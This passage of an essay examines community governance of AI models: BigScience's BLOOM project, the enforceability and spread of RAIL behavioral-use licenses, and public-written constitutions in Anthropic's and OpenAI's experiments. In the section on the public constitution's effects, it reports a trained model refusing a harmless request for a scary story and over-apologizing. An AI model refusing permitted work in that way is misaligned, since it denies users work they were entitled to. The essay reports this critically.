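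Even with better records, BigScience's membership would not have represented everyone the model could affect. The members were the model's builders, and mostly computer scientists, while millions of people speak the languages in ROOTS and anyone may use a product that relies on BLOOM. To address this, the organizers invited advocacy groups, libraries and grassroots organizations while the goals were still taking shape, and looked for chairs from varied backgrounds. But an invited linguist from Kenya does not represent Kenyans as an elected delegate would, and BigScience had no procedure for choosing delegates.

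### What happened when time ran short

BigScience never became a legal entity. The organizers considered setting one up but thought it would take too long. An informal collaboration also made it easier for employees of technology companies to join, since they often didn't need their managers to approve a formal partnership. But without legal status, BigScience could not raise money, hire staff, pay contributors or cover expenses such as licensing fees.

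BigScience's volunteers worked when their jobs allowed, but the Jean Zay supercomputer was available only for a fixed period. The groups therefore had to overlap tasks that should have been done in sequence, such as writing rules for data and collecting it. When a milestone came due and the volunteers weren't ready, Hugging Face often assigned its employees to finish the work. Akiki and colleagues say it is far from certain that the project would have succeeded without those employees. Two Hugging Face employees also managed the program, one of them full-time, and most discussion took place on the company's messaging system, where the members were guests.

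Linåker and colleagues describe the same dependence in terms of authority. Between 12 and 45 people from Hugging Face worked on the project full-time, only the company dealt with the administrators of Jean Zay, and its chief science officer, Wolf, had the final say. Wolf was also the general chair, could remove the chairs of working groups, and co-chaired the group that worked on how to share the model. Members did not elect Wolf to any of these positions.

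It is unclear how often Wolf or anyone else at Hugging Face overruled the members. Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis mention only a few cases in which participants asked an organizer to decide. Almost all the evidence comes from people close to the company. Three of the seven people who wrote the organizers' account worked there, as did all three who wrote the essay on the charter and one of Linåker's co-authors. They had little reason to exaggerate the company's power, so their admission that it had the final say is fairly credible, but their reports of how well the consensus process worked deserve more caution.

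An interviewee from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab that grew out of an online community, told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience "was done by committee", which took a lot of work and time, and that this was not a great way to govern a research project. This complaint about too much participation and the worry about Hugging Face can both be true. When committees are slow and the deadline is fixed, decisions are left to whoever has staff available, which in BigScience was Hugging Face.

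The complaint is a good argument against settling every detail by consensus, but a weaker one against letting members govern, because members can delegate. They could elect a small executive, let it act quickly, and replace it if they disliked the results. BigScience had an executive that could act quickly, but the project's members had not chosen it and could not remove it.

This evidence counts against part of Garrido-Merchán's rating of BLOOM, which he calls strong on boundaries, monitoring and collective choice, three of Ostrom's principles. His reasons are mainly that an open collaboration built the model on a public supercomputer, licensed it openly and measured its carbon emissions. Those are good grounds for praising the project's openness, but they show little about who could change its rules. He also lists a foundation as the legal form of this type of project, with BLOOM as the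 only example, though BigScience had no legal form.

Members had collective choice inside many of the working groups but not over the project as a whole, so "moderate" would be a fairer rating. For example, most of the working groups could easily have wanted to delay training by three months to finish the data-governance network. They could have objected and advised the organizers to wait, but only Hugging Face could have asked for a later slot on Jean Zay, and no committee could have ordered it to ask. If Wolf had refused, the members' only remaining option would have been to leave.

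### After the release

BigScience held its last workshop on May 27, 2022, and released BLOOM in early July under a license that forbids certain uses. A few working groups continued for a while to finish their papers. The project produced at least 16 papers.

Members of the community then moved on to other projects. A consortium funded by the European Commission worked on models that combine speech and text. BigLAM worked with data from libraries, archives and museums. Hugging Face and another company, ServiceNow, jointly led BigCode, the best known of the successors, which built models for computer code. Some contributors took code and techniques from the workshop to the AI companies Mistral and Cohere, and Hugging Face used what it had learned to improve its model hub and software. BigScience thus influenced other developers in ways that can't be measured by counting downloads of BLOOM.

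No assembly of members remained in charge of BLOOM, and the right to revise the charter was of little use once the people who held it had moved on. A temporary body can make legitimate decisions, as a constitutional convention does before it dissolves, but a convention normally leaves behind a way to amend what it wrote. BLOOM's members had no standing procedure for agreeing on a new version together, although anyone could download the model and alter a copy.

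BigScience comes closest to passing the test of control over the model. Until the release, people inside the project chose the training text, designed the model and trained it, without inheriting another developer's values. BigScience only partly passes the membership test. It knew who had registered, but its organizers set the conditions of entry, and most of the people BLOOM affects were outside the project. It also partly passes the collective choice test, for the reasons above.

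BigScience does not meet the criterion of independent means, because its computing time came from one public grant and its full-time staff from one company. Its internal enforcement was weak. Chairs upheld a code of conduct in their groups and Wolf could remove a chair, but members had no way to enforce the charter against the organizers. GENCI and IDRIS recognized the project's right to organize itself, subject to their veto. But the project had no legal entity, so its members could not collectively sign a contract or hold rights in BLOOM.

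A small association with an elected board would have improved most of these results. It could have received the grant, spoken to the administrators of Jean Zay, hired a few people and continued after the workshop ended. The organizers objected that there was no time to create one. That is reasonable for a project with a fixed slot on a supercomputer, but less so for a group that sets up the association before it applies for supercomputer time.

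## Whether a community can enforce its rules through a license

Once BigScience published BLOOM's parameters, anyone could copy them, so any rules about using the model had to accompany the copies. The members put their rules in a license. They first considered banning commercial use, but Jernite and colleagues report that commercial use was hard to define and often had little to do with the risk of harm. For example, a charity with a bad medical chatbot could do more damage than a company selling crossword clues. The members instead prohibited specific uses, and described the license as "a legal tool to assert community control over potential model misuses".

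### What the license grants and forbids

BigScience's *RAIL License v1.0* (2022), where RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, lets anyone copy, change and distribute BLOOM without paying, including for commercial purposes, as long as they follow the license's other terms.

An attachment lists 13 forbidden uses. Nobody may use BLOOM "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", or to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Other items forbid exploiting minors, impersonating people, and publishing text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. The members based the list on BLOOM's known limitations, their own opinions, scientific evidence and proposed laws such as the EU AI Act.

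BLOOM's license restricts what people do with the model but places almost no limits on its values. A company could retrain it to treat the Jain vow of *sallekhana*, a fast to death, as either suicide or a holy death, and comply with the license in both cases.

The last part requires anyone who distributes BLOOM or a modified version to give recipients a copy of the license and to put the restrictions into their own agreement "as an enforceable provision". Running the model as an online service counts as distribution, and a new model trained on BLOOM's output to imitate it counts as a modified version.

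In August 2022 BigScience adapted the text for any model as the *Open RAIL-M License* (M for "model"). It made few changes, but the new version permits impersonating someone who consents. According to the preamble, the restrictions exist so that the licensor can enforce the license against misuse.

### A forbidden sale, from breach to remedy

Suppose a company fine-tunes BLOOM (trains it further) on old asylum files and sells an immigration agency a service that predicts which applicants will commit fraud. The license allows the company to charge for the service, but its thirteenth restriction prohibits using the model in asylum processes and lists predicting fraud as an example.

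It is unclear who could sue to enforce BLOOM's license. The license names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", a group that never became a legal entity. A later definition extends "licensor" to anyone who may have rights in the model or who distributes it, which could include individual contributors and Hugging Face, whose hub distributes BLOOM. The license doesn't specify which participants count, or whether one could sue without the others. Hugging Face is probably the only candidate with enough money and lawyers to sue, and BigScience's participants have no way to make it do so.

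The asylum seekers suffer the harm, but they have no agreement with anyone in the chain. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell considers a similar case, where someone harasses him using another company's version of a BigScience model. He cannot tell whether he, BigScience or that company could sue. The BLOOM license contains the same clauses he examines. They require a distributor to make the restrictions enforceable, but not to enforce them.

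Someone would also have to discover the breach. The company runs the model on its own servers, and applicants see only the agency's decisions. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, who include designers of the RAIL licenses, call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking" in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025). A scan of published code can show that a program uses a restricted model, but is worse at showing what the program is for. Hidden fingerprints in a model might one day reveal that a service runs on BLOOM. For now, an employee or a journalist would probably have to uncover the breach.

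The license gives the licensor few ways to act against a user who breaks its rules. It ends the patent rights it grants if the user brings a patent lawsuit over the model, but no similar clause ends a user's rights for a forbidden use. The licensor reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this is hard to do when the copy is on someone else's computers. The licensor would otherwise have to sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract.

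Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that either claim would succeed in the United States. A model's parameters may be purely functional, in which case copyright does not protect them and there may be nothing to license. Some American courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows. A contract binds only the parties to it, so if the company left the restrictions out of its agreement with the agency, the agency never agreed to them. A French court might decide these questions differently.

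Henderson and Lemley found that no model developer had sought damages or a court order over such terms, though some had suspended accounts on their own platforms. They note that no developer sued when people used Stable Diffusion, an image generator with a behavioral-use license, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue website owners who misused open models in this way, but under state law. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues still described behavioral-use clauses as untested in court, and no lawsuit over a RAIL license appears to have followed.

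The licenses may have an effect despite the lack of lawsuits. Mitchell argues that a credible legal threat deters people who read the terms and have something to lose. A hospital's lawyers might notice the ban on medical advice and choose another model, and no court record would show it. But this deterrence works best on careful organizations, which are not the main worry.

### Monitoring, penalties and disputes

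Elinor Ostrom's long-lived commons rarely needed anything as heavy as a lawsuit. In the Nepalese village with the impounded cow, a warning and then a modest fee were enough. The BLOOM license has no comparable steps:

| Ostrom's principle | What the BLOOM license provides | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by users or people who answer to them | Nobody has the task, and distributors need not report violations | Audits by outside researchers |
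| Graduated sanctions | No warning or small penalty before a lawsuit | A public request to correct the license |
| Quick, cheap, local dispute settlement | No mediator, committee or named court | Discussion pages on a model hub |

These substitutes occasionally work. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a program that finds conflicts between the licenses of software, models and datasets. They reported 60 conflicts to the projects concerned. Developers confirmed 11 and had fixed 8 when the paper appeared. Six of the 11 involved licenses written for AI, such as the Llama 2 license and OpenRAIL++, a RAIL variant. These reports resemble the farmers' verbal warning, though they concerned mismatched terms, not harmful uses.

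Wang and colleagues found that half of the license discussions about language models on Hugging Face were still unresolved after two years. Software developers on GitHub closed 61 percent of their license discussions within a day.

Better drafting could fix part of this. Mitchell describes a stronger license that would require distributors to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to the original developers, and would let victims sue. An association of the members could hold whatever rights exist in the model. But neither change would remove the doubt about copyright. A project could instead require every recipient to sign a contract before downloading, though this would make the model less open. It could also keep the files to itself, as some language communities do.

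Unlike the villagers, most of BLOOM's users had no vote on the rules and don't lose their neighbors' respect by breaking them. In the preamble to the BLOOM license, the community says it "does not aim to impose its values on potential users", but the license's 13 binding prohibitions do impose some. BigScience therefore fails the enforcement test both inside and outside the project. Even if it had passed, its members would mainly have been governing other people.

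### How far the licenses spread

The weakness of enforcement did not stop developers from adopting the licenses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted RAIL licenses on Hugging Face up to January 2024, and their 2025 paper gives a newer figure:

| Date | Models with a RAIL license | Share of models with any license |
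|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| May 2025 | About 79,000 | 12.1% |

The last count is an estimate, calculated by applying the published share to a total of almost 650,000 licensed models. If the two papers define the category the same way, the number of RAIL models nearly doubled after January 2024 while their share halved. Conventional open-source licenses covered 61.5 percent of licensed models in 2025.

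These figures overstate how many developers chose the restrictions. Image generators were the most common type of RAIL model in the 2024 study, which attributes this to Stable Diffusion. Anyone who publishes a modified Stable Diffusion has to keep its restrictions, whether or not they agree with them. RAIL licenses also ranked second by number of models but fourth by downloads.

Measured by downloads, licenses with acceptable-use policies have nevertheless been replacing licenses that allow any use, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Companies wrote some of the best-known policies, including Meta's for Llama and Google's for Gemma. The rules on harassment in both resemble those in the BigScience license, which may have influenced them, though harassment is an obvious thing to forbid.

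Most applications do not visibly pass on a model's license restrictions. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on GitHub. Where the model had an AI-specific license, only 4.2 percent of the applications with a declared license kept that type of license. StarCoder, a code-writing model from BigScience's successor BigCode, had 321 such applications, and 314 dropped its license. Permissive licenses, which allow almost any use, survived the whole chain 95.1 percent of the time.

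The study measured license labels, so it doesn't show that 96 percent of developers broke the rules. An application's own code can have a different license as long as the developer passes on the model's restrictions. If the code only downloads the model from Hugging Face to a user's computer, the developer may not be distributing the model.

That defense is weaker for people who publish a modified model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about two million models on Hugging Face and found that licenses tend to change from restrictive to permissive as people adapt one model into another. OpenRAIL licenses were among the restrictive ones that later developers replaced. A modified BLOOM is clearly a derivative under BLOOM's license, and relabeling it without the restrictions breaks the duty to pass them on.

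### The open-source objection

The Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licenses, holds that a license restricting fields of use is not open source. The principle comes from the free-software movement, whose first freedom is to run a program for any purpose. McDuff and colleagues concede that behavioral-use clauses contradict this principle. They add that the Initiative began defining open-source AI partly because such clauses were spreading.

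An Open Source Initiative working group considered what people need to use, study, modify and share BLOOM. The Initiative's *Report from BLOOM working group* lists the RAIL designer Danish Contractor among the participants. A commenter argued that BLOOM's license made it proprietary and asked why the group existed. The reply was that the Initiative had chosen systems whose developers called them open.

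The objection is partly about the meaning of a word, but the restrictions also cause practical problems. In BigScience's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher in linguistic steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text, protested that the rule requiring disclosure of machine-written text affected the whole field, since the disclosure makes the text look less ordinary. The ban on medical advice similarly has no exception for a well-tested model or a supervising doctor.

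Henderson and Lemley prefer to leave such distinctions to legislation, because private terms can discourage good-faith research and restrain competition. Legislation is also closer to self-government, since a democratic legislature, unlike BigScience, answers to many of the people it binds.

The RAIL designers have several replies. In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, they accept that openness and responsible use can conflict but call them "not mutually exclusive". In the 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues argue that legislation is slow and too general to reflect a particular model's weaknesses. A translation program with a high error rate, for example, may be fine for a tourist but dangerous in a hospital. They also argue that developers who lack the means to draft their own legal terms often have to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and not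 releasing it.

This last argument is persuasive when a developer would otherwise have kept the model private, because a restricted model gives the public more freedom than an unpublished one. It applies less well to BigScience, which had stood for openness from the start and was unlikely to withhold BLOOM. The slowness of legislation is a better defense of BigScience's choice, since the EU AI Act was still a proposal in 2022. But that justifies only a temporary measure, and the BLOOM license has no expiry date.

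*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) treats OpenRAIL as an attempt at compromise and finds that the boundary between open-source and open-weight AI is still unsettled.

### What later projects chose

BigCode kept the restrictions in its 2023 license, which builds on BigScience's, and tried to make them easier to enforce. Its *Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement* makes obeying the restrictions "a condition to the grants", so someone who breaks them arguably loses permission to use the model. That would strengthen a copyright claim, but only if copyright protects the parameters.

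Ai2, by contrast, moved away from behavioral-use licenses. It had designed its own, called ImpACT, with stricter terms for riskier material, and used one for Dolma, a collection of training text. It later moved Dolma to a permissive data license, which McDuff and colleagues say made it possible to release the OLMo models under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. The Swiss model Apertus also uses Apache 2.0. Companies have changed their licensing too. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT license, while Stable Diffusion went from a behavioral-use license to an open-source one and back.

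McDuff and colleagues attribute such changes to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court. One developer they interviewed in 2024 said people had trouble telling licenses apart. Apache 2.0 avoids the problem because companies and universities already know its terms. Ai2's models matter mainly because other researchers study and build on them, so the loss of users may outweigh the harm that a hard-to-enforce restriction would prevent.

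## Constitutions written by the public for a company's model

BLOOM's license limited what people did with the model but did not set the model's values. Outsiders can influence values more directly by writing the principles that a developer trains a model on. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, tried this in 2023 with about 1,000 Americans. Their experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, is a good case for the test of control over the model because the principles the public wrote changed how one model behaved. However, Anthropic trained that model for research, and the test concerns models that people use.

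### How a principle becomes behavior

In constitutional training, the developer gives the model a prompt and collects two possible answers. A second model, the grader, picks the answer that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that least invades privacy." The developer repeats this with many prompts and principles, then trains the model to give the kind of answer the grader picks.

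*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the public can read and debate a list of principles far more easily than the scattered judgments of paid raters. But the developer still chooses the prompts and the grader, and decides how much weight to give this training relative to other training.

### Who made each decision in 2023

The organizers were unusually open about their judgment calls. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) lists many of them, and a paper of the same name by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) gives more detail.

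The organizers first had to decide who counted as the public. They considered recruiting through social media or groups such as Black in AI, then settled on a sample of American adults representative by age, gender, income and geography. A survey company, PureSpectrum, recruited the participants. Two screening questions admitted only those who had recently read about generative AI and also discussed it with friends or family, because people in unscreened pilots had submitted confused or off-topic statements. The screening made the results cleaner, but it excluded people who had never heard of ChatGPT, even though AI systems such as a bank's chatbot may affect them too.

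The researchers then wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what a rule might look like, adapting seven of them from the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written for Claude. At least nine of the 21 seeds survive in the final text, some almost word for word, and five of those nine are among the seven from Anthropic's constitution. This suggests that the seeds made a material difference, though Anthropic thinks they probably didn't, since participants soon had plenty of one another's statements to vote on. Participants did vote for the surviving seeds, but writing the first statements gave the researchers an advantage.

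Participants voted on Polis, an open-source website for large online consultations. They saw one short statement at a time and voted to agree, disagree or pass. They could add their own statements but could not discuss them with one another. The team told participants in the instructions that it would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each.

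The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic. It removed any that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible, and any about a product's features rather than its values. One removed statement was that AI should be kept away from people with criminal records. That is arguably a statement about values, and Anthropic accepts that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions. The project kept 275 statements, about a quarter of the total.

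### How Polis measures agreement

Polis places participants on a map according to their votes, so that people who voted alike are close together, and then divides the map into opinion groups. In this case it found two, with 708 and 386 members. It gives each statement a score called group-aware consensus. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the nonprofit behind Polis, explains the calculation. For each group, take

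(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiply the results for all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 give a group that has not voted yet a neutral value of one-half, and they keep the first few votes from having an extreme effect.

Suppose that a larger group casts 100 votes on each of two statements and a smaller group casts 50:

| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
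| A | 90 agree: 91/102 = 0.89 | 40 agree: 41/52 = 0.79 | 0.70 |
| B | 98 agree: 99/102 = 0.97 | 20 agree: 21/52 = 0.40 | 0.39 |

Among all 150 voters, 87 percent agree with statement A and 79 percent with statement B, so both would easily win a simple majority. Their scores differ because each score is a product, and one low factor makes the product low.

Huang and colleagues still had to choose a cutoff score. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took public statements from the top of the ranking until those also contained 95 ideas. This put the cutoff at 0.723, so statement A would have just missed it, and two more agreements in the smaller group would have been enough to include it. They matched the number of ideas to make the two constitutions comparable, and say there was no "true" reference point. The median statement scored 0.70, close to the cutoff,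 so the number of ideas in Anthropic's document helped determine which of the public's ideas were included.

Every principle needed the support of at least roughly 72 percent of the voters in each of the two opinion groups, because the product of the two groups' fractions could reach 0.723 only if each fraction was at least 0.723. This requirement was stricter than a simple majority, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

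A minority that does not form one of Polis's groups gets no such protection. Suppose 5 percent of the people in each group belong to a small religion and reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The score is about 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, and the statement passes easily.

The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object to relying on a single division of the participants. To score a statement, they divide people by whether they approved of each of the other statements, measure support on both sides of each divide, and average the results. On real data, their measures were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's. But a minority whose views differ on only one or two statements would still have little effect on the average.

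The product can also favor uneven support. Suppose 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of them approve of a statement. If 60 percent of each group approve, the product is 0.36 (leaving out the added 1 and 2). If all 30 members of the small group approve but only 30 of the large one, the product rises to 0.43, even though most of the large group did not approve. The high cutoff kept such statements out of the 2023 constitution, but a project with a lower cutoff could let them in.

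### What happened to the statements

Researchers from both organizations then merged similar statements. Ten statements about objectivity, for example, became four principles. Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and is not sure it made the right choice. The researchers also reworded statements such as "AI should be respectful" as instructions a grader could apply, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own constitution.

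The method left out the questions on which people disagreed most. Two of the seed statements were that AI should put the common good above individual liberty and that it should do the reverse. The opinion groups split on both, so neither was included in the constitution. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but a model still has to answer questions about taxes or vaccination, and the public's constitution offers little guidance on them.

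The constitution did not rank the principles it included, either. One is to choose the response that "most discourages" self-harm, and another is to choose the response that is most accepting of people of different religions. If a user asks about *sallekhana*, the Jain vow to fast until death, these principles may lead to different answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

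Anthropic alone trained the two models, which differed only in their constitutions and were the size of Claude Instant, its small commercial model at the time. The first attempts overemphasized harmlessness, and one answered "hey" with an apology for its previous responses. The team fixed this by reducing the weight of the harmlessness training data, and found that this weighting, which no participant had voted on, mattered much more than it had expected. Anthropic also used the same prompts for both models. It later said this was probably a mistake, because few of the prompts may have raised the issues that the public's principles addressed.

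### How the two models differed

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and over half of its principles encouraged good behavior rather than discouraging bad behavior. In this case, the company's employees took more account of users abroad than the sample of Americans did. Anthropic's constitution had four principles against offending people from non-Western or less industrialized cultures, while the public's had none, although one of the seed statements had asked for respect for non-Western perspectives.

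On most tests, the two models were almost the same:

| Test | Model with the public's principles | Model with Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU: knowledge and language (percent correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics (percent correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness to human raters (Elo rating) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness to human raters (Elo rating) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

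A gap of 22 Elo points means that raters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just significant, while Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference. The paper by Huang and colleagues also labels the last row "harmfulness" in its table but "harmlessness" in its text.

The clearest difference was in social bias. In the BBQ test, a model reads a short passage and gets a question that the passage doesn't give enough information to answer. The test checks whether the model relies on a stereotype to answer it. For example, the passage might mention an old man and a young man, and the question might be which of them was bad with phones. The model with the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the difference as clear but small.

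A political test compared the models' answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys. The public's principles did not move the model toward the left or the right, and both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives. Compared with the other model, the one with the public's principles gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

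None of these tests measured whether the model obeyed its constitution. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how well such a model follows each of its principles. Huang and colleagues offer some suggestive examples, although two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's principles explained why scientists believe it happened, and the other model declined to answer.

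Short slogans can also have unintended effects. The public had approved the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", and the model refused a researcher's request for a scary story. Another principle favored responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". Asked whether it could learn new things, the model said that it was continuously learning and got smarter with more data. The model with Anthropic's principles correctly said that its knowledge came from its initial training. Probably few of the people who approved these principles wanted either result, and participants might have chosen better wording if they had seen sample answers before voting.

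### What reached Claude

Anthropic chose one of the public's principles for Claude, its widely used model. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, published with the Claude 3 models in March 2024, credits the public process with a principle that tells Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. It reports that this reduced stereotype bias, and that most of Claude's other principles had not changed since May 2023. About half of the public's concepts were already in Anthropic's constitution, so the company had perhaps three dozen new principles to choose from. Its choice fits the evidence, because disability was among the areas where the bias scores had improved most.

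In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a new constitution, which is 79 pages long according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay. In its announcement, Anthropic says it wants Claude to understand the reasons for its values, and calls the constitution the final authority on how Claude should behave. The company sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude while writing it, but the announcement does not mention a public process. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so Claude's part in the document is more visible than the public's.

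According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many said they wanted more time for life outside work. This group was much larger and more international than the participants of 2023, but answering the question gave them no vote on Claude's rules.

### OpenAI's programs for public input

In 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to outside teams that would test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI should follow. It said from the start that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. It later set up a research team on what it calls collective alignment.

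OpenAI's constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI then ran a fuller exercise, reported in *Collective alignment* (2025), with roughly 1,000 participants who lived in 19 countries. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English.

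OpenAI chose prompts for which the right behavior is debatable and showed participants four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and explained their rankings, but did not vote on rules. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the two sets of rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

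The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, and the company says this probably affected how the model interpreted the document. The model might therefore have favored popular answers even where the text did not clearly call for them.

Researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes to the Model Spec that would narrow the gaps. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The reviewers were less likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules. The participants never reviewed the proposed changes, so OpenAI could not be sure it had understood their views correctly.

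The reviewers had some good reasons not to simply follow the rankings. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a rule that seems harmless in one conversation may allow political manipulation on a large scale. In OpenAI's example, people who ranked answers about erotica had not been thinking about children's safety. A longer process could have asked the participants to resolve these problems, but OpenAI had its own staff do it.

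The public had less part in writing the rules in this exercise than in Anthropic's experiment, but its input could reach the product more directly, because OpenAI set out to revise the document it uses for its current models. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public set the objectives and experts write the rules for achieving them. On self-harm, for example, the public might ask a model to keep people safe without lecturing them, and clinicians would decide when it should suggest a helpline. This would avoid problems like the refused scary story, but it would give the experts much of the discretion that the researchers had in 2023.

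### Consultation and authority

An organization that consults a group still makes the decision itself. A group has authority if its decision takes effect even when the organization dislikes it. Consultation and authority lead to the same result when the public and the company agree, so neither OpenAI's 80 percent figure nor Anthropic's disability principle can show that the public had authority. Disagreements can show who had it, and in both programs the company decided those.

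A company could also choose an arrangement in between, such as promising to publish a reasoned reply to every recommendation, or to adopt each one unless an independent panel accepted its reasons for refusing. OpenAI took a small step toward the first by explaining some of its refusals and releasing the participants' answers, but it did so voluntarily.

Authority also has to last. The forest users of Jyalachitti in Nepal could make a rule and later change it. The 2023 participants had one session each, never met as a body, and had no part in changing or enforcing the rules they helped make. When Anthropic replaced its list of principles a little over two years later, they had no right to object and no organization to object through.

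No public constitution appears to have bound a developer by late 2026. In August, *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (Frazier, 2026) presented the work of a group of scholars and practitioners, including one from the Collective Intelligence Project. The group wrote that society has democratic ways to contest other important decisions but has established none for AI constitutions, and that the companies' experiments fall short. The group also asked what could give any process the authority to bind a private developer. The agenda left the detailed questions blank and invited readers to supply them, which suggests how new the subject is.

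### Whether a public constitution could become binding

Critics argue that a company keeps all the power if it may ignore the result of a public consultation. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) makes a version of this argument. It holds that a few firms are writing the rules of a new system without input from citizens and that only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful, and it calls for civil society to build an alternative. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* adds that Claude's constitution is a tool for training, not a source of legal liability, and that its lofty ethical language may mislead people about how the company governs itself. On this view, consulting the public could do harm by making a private decision look democratic.

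About a thousand citizens voted on rules for Anthropic and about as many ranked answers for OpenAI, so the claim that citizens have had no input is too strong. But the critics are right that the participants lacked power, because Anthropic could have adopted all 75 principles or none, and the participants could have done nothing about either choice.

Defenders reply that somebody had to show the method works before anyone could make it binding. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project called the experiment a success and hoped developers would build such processes into their main models. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri goes further in his proposal for "public constitutional AI". He wants ordinary citizens to help write the principles that AI systems follow, so that public authorship gives those principles legitimacy.

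The experiment refuted one objection, that a model trained on the public's principles would be noticeably less capable or helpful. But nobody measured how well the model followed its principles or tested a way to settle conflicts between them. The method also suited the kind of constitution Anthropic used in 2023, a list of separate sentences. People can vote on "AI should be respectful" in a few seconds, but they can't vote on a 79-page argument that way. They could still choose between competing drafts or decide how to rank values such as safety and helpfulness.

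It was probably good that the 2023 constitution did not bind Anthropic, because a binding version would have dropped the principles about non-Western users and required the company to get permission to correct the rule about scary answers. These are objections to giving a single unrevised vote permanent force, and they are much weaker against a standing assembly that hears from experts, sees how the model behaves and can amend its own text.

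Making such an assembly's decisions binding is as much a legal problem as a technical one. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue that the US First Amendment protects much of what an AI constitution contains, because identifiable people wrote it to express a company's values. A law that dictated those values would therefore probably fail in court. Their argument seems to apply even if a citizens' assembly wrote the required text, since the law would still dictate what a company's document says. They think the government could more easily require companies to disclose their constitutions, regulate conduct, or refuse to buy models that do not meet its specifications.

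Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a People's AI Constitution Council, a body of randomly selected citizens that would choose a small set of model constitutions. A company would have to adopt one to be eligible for federal contracts. The government's buying power would give citizens authority over companies that want those contracts, though a company could forgo them or perhaps keep a separate model for the government. Politicians can use the same buying power. McMullan and Frazier point out that the federal order on "Preventing Woke AI" already rests on the government's freedom to choose what it buys, and a future administration could abolish the Council and write the specifications itself.

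A company could also give outsiders binding power over its model's constitution. Anthropic has given an outside body, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect some of its directors. It could similarly let an elected or randomly selected assembly veto changes to Claude's constitution. Competition makes such a veto unlikely, because a company that needed an assembly's consent to fix a problem would move more slowly than its rivals. A veto limited to a few basic principles would slow it less.

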